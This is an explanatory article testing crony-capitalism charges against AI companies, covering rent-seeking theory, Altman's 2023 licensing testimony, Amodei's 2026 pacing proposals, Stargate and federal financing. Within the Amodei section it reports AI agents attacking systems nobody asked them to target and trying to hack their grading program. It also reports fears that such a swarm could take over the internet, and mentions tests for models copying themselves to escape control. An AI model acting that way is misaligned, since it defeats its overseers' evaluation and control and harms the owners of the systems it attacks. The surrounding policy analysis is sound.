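# Crony capitalism charges against AI companies' dealings with government

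## What crony capitalism means and how a charge of it can be tested

Critics on the American left and right accuse AI companies of crony capitalism, which means making money through government favour instead of by serving customers. They cite the companies' lobbying, government contracts and calls for licensing, such as the one Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made to the Senate in May 2023. They also cite official support for projects such as Stargate, a privately funded data-centre venture that President Trump announced at the White House in January 2025.

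Crony capitalism is an arrangement in which firms profit from favours that officials grant selectively, often in return for support or through personal ties. The favour may be a contract, a permit, a cheap loan or a rule that keeps rivals out. What the firm gains from it is a rent, the economist's word for income above what a firm would earn in a competitive market. Rent-seeking means spending effort or money to obtain a rent through politics instead of through production. (David Henderson, in an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, calls the label unfortunate and would have preferred "privilege seeking".)

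The phrase "crony capitalism" began as a magazine headline about the Philippines under President Ferdinand Marcos, whose associates dominated the economy through insider deals. In *The Night I Invented Crony Capitalism*, George Taber recalls writing the headline in April 1980, when he was business editor of *Time*. Barry Popik's *Crony Capitalism* traces the phrase to the issue of 24 August 1981, and Word Spy's *crony capitalism* quotes that issue, so Taber's date is probably more than a year too early.

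By the late 1990s journalists were applying the phrase to much of Asia, especially Indonesia under Suharto, who held power from 1967 to 1998. *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, a study of Indonesian manufacturing, cites estimates that Suharto's family amassed between $15 billion and $35 billion during his rule. Indonesians widely understood that a business did better if its owners pleased the family.

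### Rents and the four favours

*The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, published by Anne Krueger in 1974, introduced the term rent-seeking in a study of import licences. When a government limits imports, a licence to import is worth money, so firms compete for it. How they compete depends on how officials allocate the licences. If each firm receives licences in proportion to the size of its factory, firms build larger factories than they need. If officials decide case by case, firms spend money on trips to the capital, on bribes, or on jobs for officials' relatives and for the officials themselves after they retire. Both are rent-seeking, but cronies do best when officials decide case by case.

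Krueger also estimated the value of the licences. In a sample of Turkish imports from 1968, goods that cost 1,443 million lira to import, including duties, sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 per cent markup on the import cost, Krueger attributed the remaining 1,404 million lira or so to the licences. Scaled up to all imports, this was roughly 15 per cent of Turkey's national product. For India in 1964, Krueger estimated rents of all kinds at 7.3 per cent of national income. Krueger acknowledged that both figures are rough.

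Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that the money firms spend on winning a privilege is itself a waste, on top of the loss from higher prices. In Henderson's example, a steel company that pays a million dollars to lobby for import restrictions uses up real resources to move money from other people to itself. Tullock later tentatively suggested that democracies do not spend very much in this way.

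George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971, asked what an industry can get from government in the first place. On the usual account, governments impose regulation to protect the public. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, and that the rules mostly work for the industry's benefit. The state has a power that no firm has, the power to coerce, and Stigler listed four favours that an industry may seek from it:

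- A subsidy. American airlines had collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, whether or not they carried mail.
- Control over entry by new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Such a rule is a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or rule that new competitors must overcome and that protects established firms.
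- Help against substitutes, or for complements. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
- Price-fixing. A ban on paying interest on demand deposits spared banks from having to compete for most depositors.

Cash looks like the simplest of these, but Stigler explained why powerful industries often ask for something else. The American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have served the industry as well. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with anyone who opened a new refinery. Stigler therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, which is why economists of this school are suspicious when a leading company asks for licensing.

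Stigler's evidence was weaker than the theory's fame suggests. One test compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways hauled freight over long distances and so were less threatened by competition from trucks. This fits the theory, but a critique in ProMarket notes that Stigler's regressions were very basic and that he admitted his data were crude. The critique also notes that in the 1970s and early 1980s the United States scrapped much of its control over entry and prices in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications. Such rapid deregulation is hard to explain if industries control their own regulation.

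Bruce Yandle's 1983 account, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, leaves more room for the public's motives. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal rules as a government economist in the 1970s, and was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly ones. Some were afraid he would get the rules scrapped. His theory is that regulation lasts when one group backs it on moral grounds and another for profit. Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they have no legal competition that day. Politicians can then serve the bootleggers while talking truthfully about the Baptists' concerns.

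Four decades later, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied the theory to Altman's call for licensing. He allowed that the appeal might be altruistic ("who can know?") but still saw a potential bootlegger in it, since a sheltered market could favour the company that helped set the standards. The theory doesn't establish whether the Baptists are right, though, because Sunday drinking may do harm whoever profits from the ban. A bootlegger in the coalition is a reason to read the rule closely, but doesn't refute the case for it.

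### Cronyism and capture

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss add that the steering must be consistent or repeated, and that the industry must have brought it about by its own intent and action. They include the writing of laws as well as their enforcement, and the weakening of rules, which they call corrosive capture. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Officials under George W. Bush used it to deregulate.

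Capture can benefit a whole industry without any personal ties, while cronyism involves favours to particular firms that others do not receive. The Civil Aeronautics Board is the standard example of suspected capture without cronyism. It kept new carriers out, which protected every established trunk airline, whether or not the airline had a friend on the board. In the Philippines in 1981, cronyism existed without capture, because no regulator had to bend a rule for President Marcos's friends to stay in charge of companies. The state had taken stakes in troubled companies, which critics called nationalisation, but "Marcos' pals are still running the companies," according to the *Time* passage that Word Spy quotes.

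Complaints about AI companies mix the two. *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, by the left-leaning watchdog group Public Citizen, accuses OpenAI, Altman and others of tying their fortunes to serving President Trump's agenda, which is a charge of cronyism in the strict sense. *The Great AI Grift* (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, 2026), also from the left, describes a "government-backed heist". On the right, The Blaze's *Time to pump the brakes on Big Tech's AI boondoggle* (2025) objects to tax breaks, zoning exemptions and energy favours for data centres. Whether those count as cronyism depends on whether a state offers the same terms to anyone who builds there.

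The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that large companies will work hardest to shape a badly designed AI law because its gains go to a few of them, while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else. This argument about capture does not depend on friendships. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejects the word "capture" on the ground that big business is "the father of the regulations" and so has no need to capture them. Carpenter and Moss define capture more broadly, so that an industry that originates a rule against the public interest has captured it.

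### What a connection is worth

Profits are a poor guide to the value of political connections, because a well-connected firm may spend much of what it gains from its connections on maintaining them. Raymond Fisman's 2001 study, *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, used share prices instead. Rumours about President Suharto's health unsettled the Jakarta stock market several times in the 1990s. If a firm's value depended on Suharto's goodwill, news that he was ill should have hurt its share price more than those of other firms.

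Fisman measured dependence with an index from the Castle Group, a Jakarta consultancy that had scored the 25 largest Indonesian business groups from one (least dependent on political connections) to five (most). Companies belonging to Suharto's children scored five. Together, the groups had 79 firms on the stock exchange. Fisman searched news reports for the rumours, found six episodes between January 1995 and April 1997, and compared the firms' returns in each. The more dependent firms did worse in all six.

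The gap also grew with the seriousness of the rumour, which Fisman gauged by how far the Jakarta market fell after allowing for movements elsewhere in Asia. The full equation was

R = a + r₁·POL + r₂·NR + r₃·(NR × POL) + error

where R is the return on a firm's shares during an episode, POL is the firm's score minus one (so that it runs from 0 to 4), and NR is the adjusted return on the whole market. The estimate that matters is r₃, which came out at 0.28. When the market fell by 1 per cent on news about Suharto, a firm one step higher on the index fell by roughly a further 0.28 per cent.

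None of the rumours amounted to Suharto's death, so Fisman had to extrapolate to estimate the full value of a connection. He asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would fall if Suharto died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20 per cent. Putting that figure into the equation gives a loss of about 5.8 percentage points for each step on the index, or about 23 points between the most and least dependent firms.

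Fisman tested whether connected firms were simply more sensitive to bad news of any kind, and found that dependence on Suharto made no difference to returns in the days after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997. Other weaknesses are harder to remove. The index rests on the opinions of a few consultants. The 23-point figure lies far outside the range of the data, as Fisman acknowledges, and Suharto's fall in May 1998 could not confirm it, because riots, a collapsing currency and an international rescue package came at the same time. Share prices also measure only what investors believe a connection is worth, not which favours firms received or whether anyone else had a better claim to them.

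The method works best where one person decides everything. Fisman cites Brian Roberts's 1990 study of the unexpected death of the American senator Henry Jackson. Shares in companies with ties to Jackson fell, and those in companies with ties to his successor on the Armed Services Committee rose, but the movements were small. In a country with many centres of power, ties to one politician seldom account for a quarter of a company's value.

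### The four questions

Evidence that a connection has value does not prove that a particular favour was corrupt or unjustified. Carpenter and Moss think writers on capture have been careless about this sort of gap. Every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who follows Stigler's advice to infer a law's true purpose from its effects will always find winners. Their gains may come from coincidence, a mistake or a rule that serves the public well. Evidence of motive is not enough either. Police will want to question a son who was heard quarrelling with his father days before the father's murder, but the quarrel alone will not convict him.

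They therefore ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- Provide a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account definite enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong.
- Show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted with intent in pursuit of the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

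This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss say airline regulation is perhaps the American case that comes closest to meeting it, but even there they call the proof of the industry's intent and action "elusive". They accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but they think false alarms are currently the more common error. The public interest is the part of the standard most open to dispute. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging it by the intent of the statutes that Congress has passed. That works when an agency has strayed from its statute, but it doesn't help when the complaint is about the statute itself. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, an article on how people use the term in practice, notes that scholars have not yet found an objective way to identify capture.

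A charge of cronyism needs a slightly different test because it depends on who received the favour. This reference's own test, the four questions below, combines Carpenter and Moss's requirements for a stated public interest and evidence of influence with questions about the favour's value and selectivity.

1. What is the favour, and what is it worth? A complaint that a company is "close to" an administration names no favour. A contract, a loan guarantee or an exemption can at least have a rough price, by methods such as Krueger's or Fisman's.
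2. Is it open to every qualifying firm, or do officials grant it by discretion? A tax credit that any company can claim on published conditions may be wasteful, but it is not cronyism. Officials can, however, write conditions that only one firm meets.
3. Did influence plausibly cause it? A donation followed by a favour establishes a motive and an order of events. It counts for more if officials changed course after the contact, or passed over a rival with a better offer.
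4. Would a disinterested official have reason to grant it anyway? This covers both the policy and the choice of recipient. An official might have excellent grounds for buying a product and none for buying it from a friend without competition.

The charge is strongest where a government gave a chosen firm a valuable favour, influence explains the choice, and no disinterested official would have made it. Most real cases will meet only some of these conditions. The Civil Aeronautics Board gave something valuable to all the established trunk airlines alike, so the complaint against it is regulatory capture rather than cronyism, even if the public gained little. If a donor's firm wins a government contract on price in an open competition, those facts alone do not show cronyism.

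## Licensing and federal limits on AI models, from Altman in 2023 to Amodei in 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to consider requiring companies to get a government license, which officials could revoke, to develop or release certain AI models. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the big AI companies. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before Congress to "plead with us to regulate them".

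### The hearing of May 2023

According to the rush transcript of the hearing in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman raised licensing himself in his opening statement, for models above "a threshold of capabilities". Senator Lindsey Graham pushed the idea harder than anyone. Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and he wanted an AI agency that could issue licences and take them away. Altman agreed, saying "We've been calling for this."

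IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to build on existing regulators. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, Montgomery replied "I don't think so", conceding only that some AI tools might need a licence. She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a specialised agency.

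Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave three:

- A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence.
- Models would have to pass safety tests before release. One test might check whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
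- Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job, but offered to recommend qualified people. An agency that takes staffing advice from the companies it licenses is at obvious risk of regulatory capture, even if the advice is well meant.

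Altman wanted the licensing requirement to be narrow. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licence, and that he was thinking of models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold based on the computing power that goes into a model would be easiest, but that he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as help to create new biological agents. Startups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would face lighter rules. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

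Marcus said he agreed with everything Altman had just said, and warned of "regulatory capture", in which government would only appear to act while the cost of its rules kept out "the little players". Some reports wrongly attribute this warning to Altman. Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more.

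Altman's answer to Booker on corporate concentration gave critics more grounds for their charge. He expected that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and saw some benefit in having fewer to watch. He also said that consumers needed a choice. But the head of a company that expects to be one of the few has an interest in regulators seeing the same benefit.

### Who would pay for a licence

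In his 2024 reply to Altman in Reason, Bruce Yandle went beyond his bootleggers-and-Baptists reading of the testimony. He used "cozy crony capitalism" to mean a system in which companies, interest groups and officials meet continuously to manage an industry. Microsoft and Google had also called for regulation, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had compared an AI licence to a driving licence. Yandle was especially wary of "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products alongside regulators, because rivals could learn what each was developing while officials looked on. This amounts to predicting a cartel with official approval. The charge is closer to capture than to cronyism in the strict sense, because Yandle did not identify a favour that OpenAI had already received and the gains he feared would go to the leading companies together.

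Writers at Econlib and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity make a simpler objection, that licensing is a barrier to entry. Suppose, for illustration, that a licence costs $5 million a year in fees, tests and lawyers, whatever the size of the company.

| Cost of the licence as a share of revenue | Large company ($10 billion a year) | Small company ($10 million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer needs a licence | 0.05% | 50% |
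| Only models above a capability threshold need one, and the small company's model is below it | 0.05% | 0% |
| The small company's model crosses the threshold | 0.05% | 50% |

A threshold therefore answers the objection for most small companies, and even gives them a slight advantage. But it depends on the model, not the company's size, so a small company with an unusually good model would have to give up half its revenue or keep the model below the threshold. More companies would face that choice as training became cheaper. If a model at the threshold costs $100 million to train today, and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $6 million in four years. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare newcomers, but a cheaply trained model that can help make a biological weapon is as dangerous as an expensive one.

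Licensing poses further problems for open-weight developers, who publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. They may earn nothing from the model, so any fixed fee would be too much. Because an agency can withdraw a licence but cannot recall downloaded copies, a cautious one would probably demand more evidence of safety before release or refuse permission altogether. Refusal might be right, but it would still remove some of OpenAI's cheapest competition.

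Congress could reduce the barrier by charging fees in proportion to revenue. At 0.05 per cent, the small company in the example would pay $5,000. Someone would still have to pay for the tests, probably taxpayers or the larger companies. Established developers would have an advantage under any fee schedule because they already do much of this testing. In the written version of his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described more than six months of evaluation before the release of GPT-4, with outside experts probing it for weaknesses. A rule requiring such testing would have added little to OpenAI's costs.

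### The licence that never came

There was still no federal licence for AI models when Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, and he took a different position from the one he had taken in 2023. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be disastrous. The question was leading, and a person can oppose a heavy-handed system while favouring a narrow one. But in 2023 Altman had justified licensing by the power of future systems. OpenAI's models were much more capable by 2025, so by his own reasoning the case for a licence should have become stronger.

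Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency cannot prove cronyism, because Congress did not create the agency and nobody profited from it. At most, the proposal shows an attempt at rent-seeking. Its failure is also evidence that Altman's influence was limited, since senators from both parties praised the idea at a friendly hearing and Congress still did not adopt it.

Altman's change of position does not show whether he originally wanted a licence to keep out competitors or for safety. Either motive would have given him more reason to support licensing by the time he abandoned it, because OpenAI had more competitors and the risks he had described were closer. He may have been adjusting to an administration that disliked regulation.

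### Pacing the frontier

The next major request came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, must improve them more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

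He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

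Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly risk breaking antitrust law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver. Governments would only have to permit the companies' safety talks, not join them. Altman matched the pledge on evaluators within a day, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, posted "Dario is right". Altman soon added that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

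On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs had no leaked documents and relied almost entirely on the executives' public statements. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they alleged that the companies had agreed to slow down competing products, which could harm paying subscribers. They did not allege that the safety concerns were fake.

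The waiver is the part of the September essay that most resembles a favour. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but it can avoid this if they slow down too. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible reason to coordinate, but cartel members also coordinate to avoid losing business to one another.

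Lawyers and commentators disagree on whether the companies need an antitrust waiver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion, or whether the agencies should give clearer guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". If the law already permits honest safety talks, a waiver would mostly protect collusion. But plaintiffs in antitrust cases can win triple damages, and the risk of a suit may deter companies from talks that a court would have allowed.

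In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the frontier generally. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Such a law would reduce the need for a waiver, because companies would not have to agree with each other on a waiting period that the law already required.

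On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This revived the capability threshold of 2023, but companies would agree to it among themselves instead of needing a licence.

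### Five objections and the safety case

The critics of these plans agree that the companies should not write their own rules, but they agree on little else. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the regulation itself. In a September post quoted in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), he told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law must give way "so you can form a cartel", and said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that he also called the November plan "regulatory capture". Timothy Carney also objects from the right, but he rejects the word "capture" because he thinks the regulations came from big business in the first place.

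Erick Erickson, the conservative columnist who quoted Sacks, would rely on the courts. He argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily, while liability grows with the harm a product does. He noted that Amodei's September essay left liability out. Erickson also pointed out that investors in Anthropic, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund much of the movement for AI regulation. That is a conflict of interest, but both men were paying for work on AI safety before Anthropic existed, so their grants are weak evidence of a plan to enrich it. Erickson also claimed that Anthropic would clear a federal threshold based on model size while startups would not. But if the threshold only decides who needs approval, a startup below it is exempt. His claim is stronger for open models, which he put about four months behind the best closed ones, because they would soon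 cross any fixed threshold.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wanted more government involvement. He thought Amodei's concern was genuine, but that his proposals all benefited Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt practices it already had. He also doubted that evaluators working in Anthropic's offices could stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the staff around them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors can do similar work because the law places them in banks and violations can lead to fines. Without such powers, Karpf expected something like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited until both collapsed. The November plan would partly address this by putting embedded evaluators into law, though their independence would still depend on who chose and paid them.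 Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise thought Trump was a fool to say that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The safety case answers some of these objections better than others. Liability applies only after the harm, and a company that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage might be unable to pay for it. Lawsuits can also be too slow. Amodei observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models which could hardly program four years earlier now write most of the leading AI companies' code, so a ten-year lawsuit would probably concern a technology long out of use. On barriers to entry, Lawfare noted his repeated insistence that rules should spare smaller companies away from the frontier. The safety case is weakest on who should be in charge. The danger Amodei describes is a reason to have evaluators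 and speed limits, but it does not follow that the leading companies should set the limits or pick the evaluators.

Companies can turn even a sincerely proposed rule to their own ends. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are susceptible to capture even though researchers, politicians and the public support them. Capture is easier in AI because the companies employ so many of the people who understand the models. At the 2023 hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that without enough money and scientific expertise a new agency would let the companies "run circles around" it. Its staff would then have to ask the companies which tests were practical, and the companies would tend to suggest the ones they already ran.

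### The four questions applied

The 2023 licence was worth nothing to OpenAI because Congress never created it. As of early December 2026, the companies did not have the antitrust waiver either, though it could be worth a great deal to those it covered.

**Is it open to every qualifying firm?** A licence for models above a published threshold would be open to every firm that qualified, so the complaint against it is about regulatory capture, not cronyism. Whether the waiver would be open to all depends on its terms. If it covered only the companies already in the talks, officials would be granting a privilege to a handful of named competitors.

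Neither the licence nor the waiver exists yet, so company influence cannot have caused either. One of the president's own advisers has also publicly attacked the waiver, which counts against the charge of cronyism. Anthropic has had more success on evaluators. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry, but this alone does not show that his company's lobbying was the reason.

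**Would a disinterested official have reason to grant it anyway?** An official would probably have reason to require testing and outside audits. In 2023 Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, and Karpf and Noah, who distrust the companies, also want regulation. The waiver is harder to justify, since Congress could impose the same delay on every frontier developer by law. An official might also want evaluators inside each company, but would have little reason to let the companies choose them.

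## Stargate, government stakes in AI companies and federal contracts

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with SoftBank, described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. The American government put in no money. SoftBank was responsible for the financing, and Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that it would borrow part of the first $100 billion from outside lenders.

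### Publicity and material help

The history of Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, suggests that the project did not depend on Trump, although Altman told him at the announcement, "We wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President." The research group Epoch AI tracks the site by satellite, and its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), which recruits businesses to the city, traces the project to its 2021 partnership with Lancium, the owner of the campus. Data Center Dynamics reported Ellison's statement at the White House that ten data centres were already under construction.

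In *Race to build more AI infrastructure dominates tech*, Lazzaro (2025) wrote that the announcement looked like a collection of earlier deals and loose plans, put together to give Trump an early political win. In return, the companies got the president's public endorsement, which may have made lenders and local officials more willing to deal with them, though nobody can reliably estimate what that was worth. Trump also promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies generate electricity. Quick permits are very valuable to a company that is paying for idle chips. But Biden had signed an order shortly before leaving office to open federal sites to data centres and speed up their permits, so the policy can be explained without personal ties to Trump.

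In Abilene, the most valuable help on record came from local government. The city council gave the project an 85 per cent tax abatement, according to *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026). *Project Radiance* (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2025) estimated that the eight buildings would bring the city $22.6 million a year in property tax for 20 years. If that estimate already allows for the abatement, and the abatement lasts all 20 years, the full bill would have been about $151 million a year, of which the city is waiving about $128 million. The city loses that revenue only if the developers would have built in Abilene without the abatement.

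The abatement was selective, because officials negotiated it for one project, and the city and county had not granted one for over a decade. But Abilene's dealings with Lancium began four years before Stargate was announced, so OpenAI's standing with Trump is a poor explanation for it. A council with no ties to the industry might well have agreed to the same terms, since 15 per cent of a very large tax bill is worth more than all the tax on undeveloped land. Abilene may still have made a bad bargain. According to Hunt and colleagues, average rent there rose by nearly 50 per cent in a year, to almost $2,600 a month, and some residents blamed the thousands of workers who had come to build the data centres.

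Epoch AI estimated that all eight buildings were running by November 2026, with 824 megawatts of computing capacity that had cost $31.2 billion, about 6 per cent of the $500 billion. Oracle had confirmed six of the eight in September. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had counted six more American sites under development and put the planned total at over 9 gigawatts, roughly the peak electricity demand of New York City.

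### Federal land in Ohio

The federal government gave much more direct help to a project in Pike County, Ohio, which OpenAI joined in August 2026 but does not call part of Stargate. In March, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) set out plans for SB Energy, a SoftBank company, to build a 10-gigawatt data centre at a former uranium enrichment plant that the department owns. Gas-fired power stations would be built with $33.3 billion that Japan had promised under a trade deal with Trump. SB Energy would spend $4.2 billion on transmission lines so that local households did not have to pay for them. Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), citing Heatmap News, reported that the administration was also rushing the environmental review of the power plant.

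OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the site and will start paying for each part when it is finished (OpenAI, 2026). The company thanked the Trump administration for its leadership in redeveloping the land.

The county's tax terms were still under negotiation in late November. A draft term sheet that Pike County (2026) released for public comment would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, the company would pay $120 million early and then about $5.4 million a year for each working building, or $1.5 billion in total if it builds all 17. Sales tax may matter more, because the chips will cost far more than the buildings. If the site takes $200 billion of chips, a hypothetical 1 per cent local sales tax would raise $2 billion. The draft would guarantee the county between $1.5 billion and $2.25 billion over 15 years if the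 state exempts the company from sales tax, but the two sides had not settled the conditions.

The charge of cronyism has a stronger basis in this project than in Abilene, because the land and the Japanese money are valuable and federal officials had discretion over both. The plant was on a published list of 16 federal sites to which the department could invite technology companies, according to Newsday (2026), so other developers at least knew it was available. But the department's announcement mentions neither a rival bid nor the rent, and without that information it is impossible to say whether SB Energy paid a fair price. Son's appearance with Trump in January 2025 shows only that he had access to Trump before the deal. Another, more ordinary explanation is that Japanese investment money tends to go to Japanese companies.

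An official with no stake in the deal would have good reasons to put a contaminated site back to use, especially when the developer pays for the power lines. Those reasons justify the project but don't explain why SB Energy should have it. An open auction would have been an inexpensive way to choose the developer.

OpenAI has since asked for some of these terms to become law. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that on 5 November the company promised to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, and called on lawmakers to require the same of other developers. Two days earlier, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress after campaigning for limits on data-centre construction. Such a law would also raise costs for smaller rivals, so OpenAI could probably be called a "bootlegger" in Yandle's sense, but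 it would stop companies from passing their costs on to households.

### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking for banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen". A government backstop is a promise to cover losses or guarantee debts if a private borrower cannot pay. Within hours Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

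Altman went further the next day, writing that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that America had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he did not think anyone had really asked for a bailout.

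In a letter to the White House on 27 October, however, OpenAI had asked for the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which refunds 35 per cent of the cost of building a chip factory, to be extended to AI data centres, the makers of AI servers, and grid equipment such as transformers. A data centre with $10 billion of qualifying costs would receive $3.5 billion. The letter also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers. Altman said that OpenAI had discussed guarantees only for chip factories. The letter is consistent with this, but his denial did not mention the tax credit, which would have helped data centres directly.

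An example with invented figures shows why a company might prefer a guarantee to cash. Suppose a developer borrows $100 billion for ten years, and a federal guarantee lowers its interest rate by two percentage points. It saves $2 billion a year, or $20 billion in all. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that it defaults at some point and that half the money is lost. The expected cost to taxpayers is

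0.10 × 0.50 × $100 billion = $5 billion

The guarantee has a nine in ten chance of costing taxpayers nothing, which makes it easy for politicians to grant, and a one in ten chance of costing them $50 billion. The developer saves more than taxpayers expect to lose because private lenders charge extra for loans that tend to fail in a slump, when other borrowers are failing too. The guarantee moves that risk to taxpayers, who are not paid to bear it. The government could charge a fee, but $500 million a year would only cover the expected loss, and the developer would still be $1.5 billion a year better off.

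The backstop fails the first of the four questions about cronyism because OpenAI did not receive one. Friar's remark shows at most that the company had thought about asking. The tax credit would have been a large favour, but not a selective one, because any company that built a qualifying data centre could have claimed it, including OpenAI's competitors. Whether a disinterested official would grant it depends on how many data centres companies would build without it, and in 2025 they were building very quickly.

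### The case against a bailout

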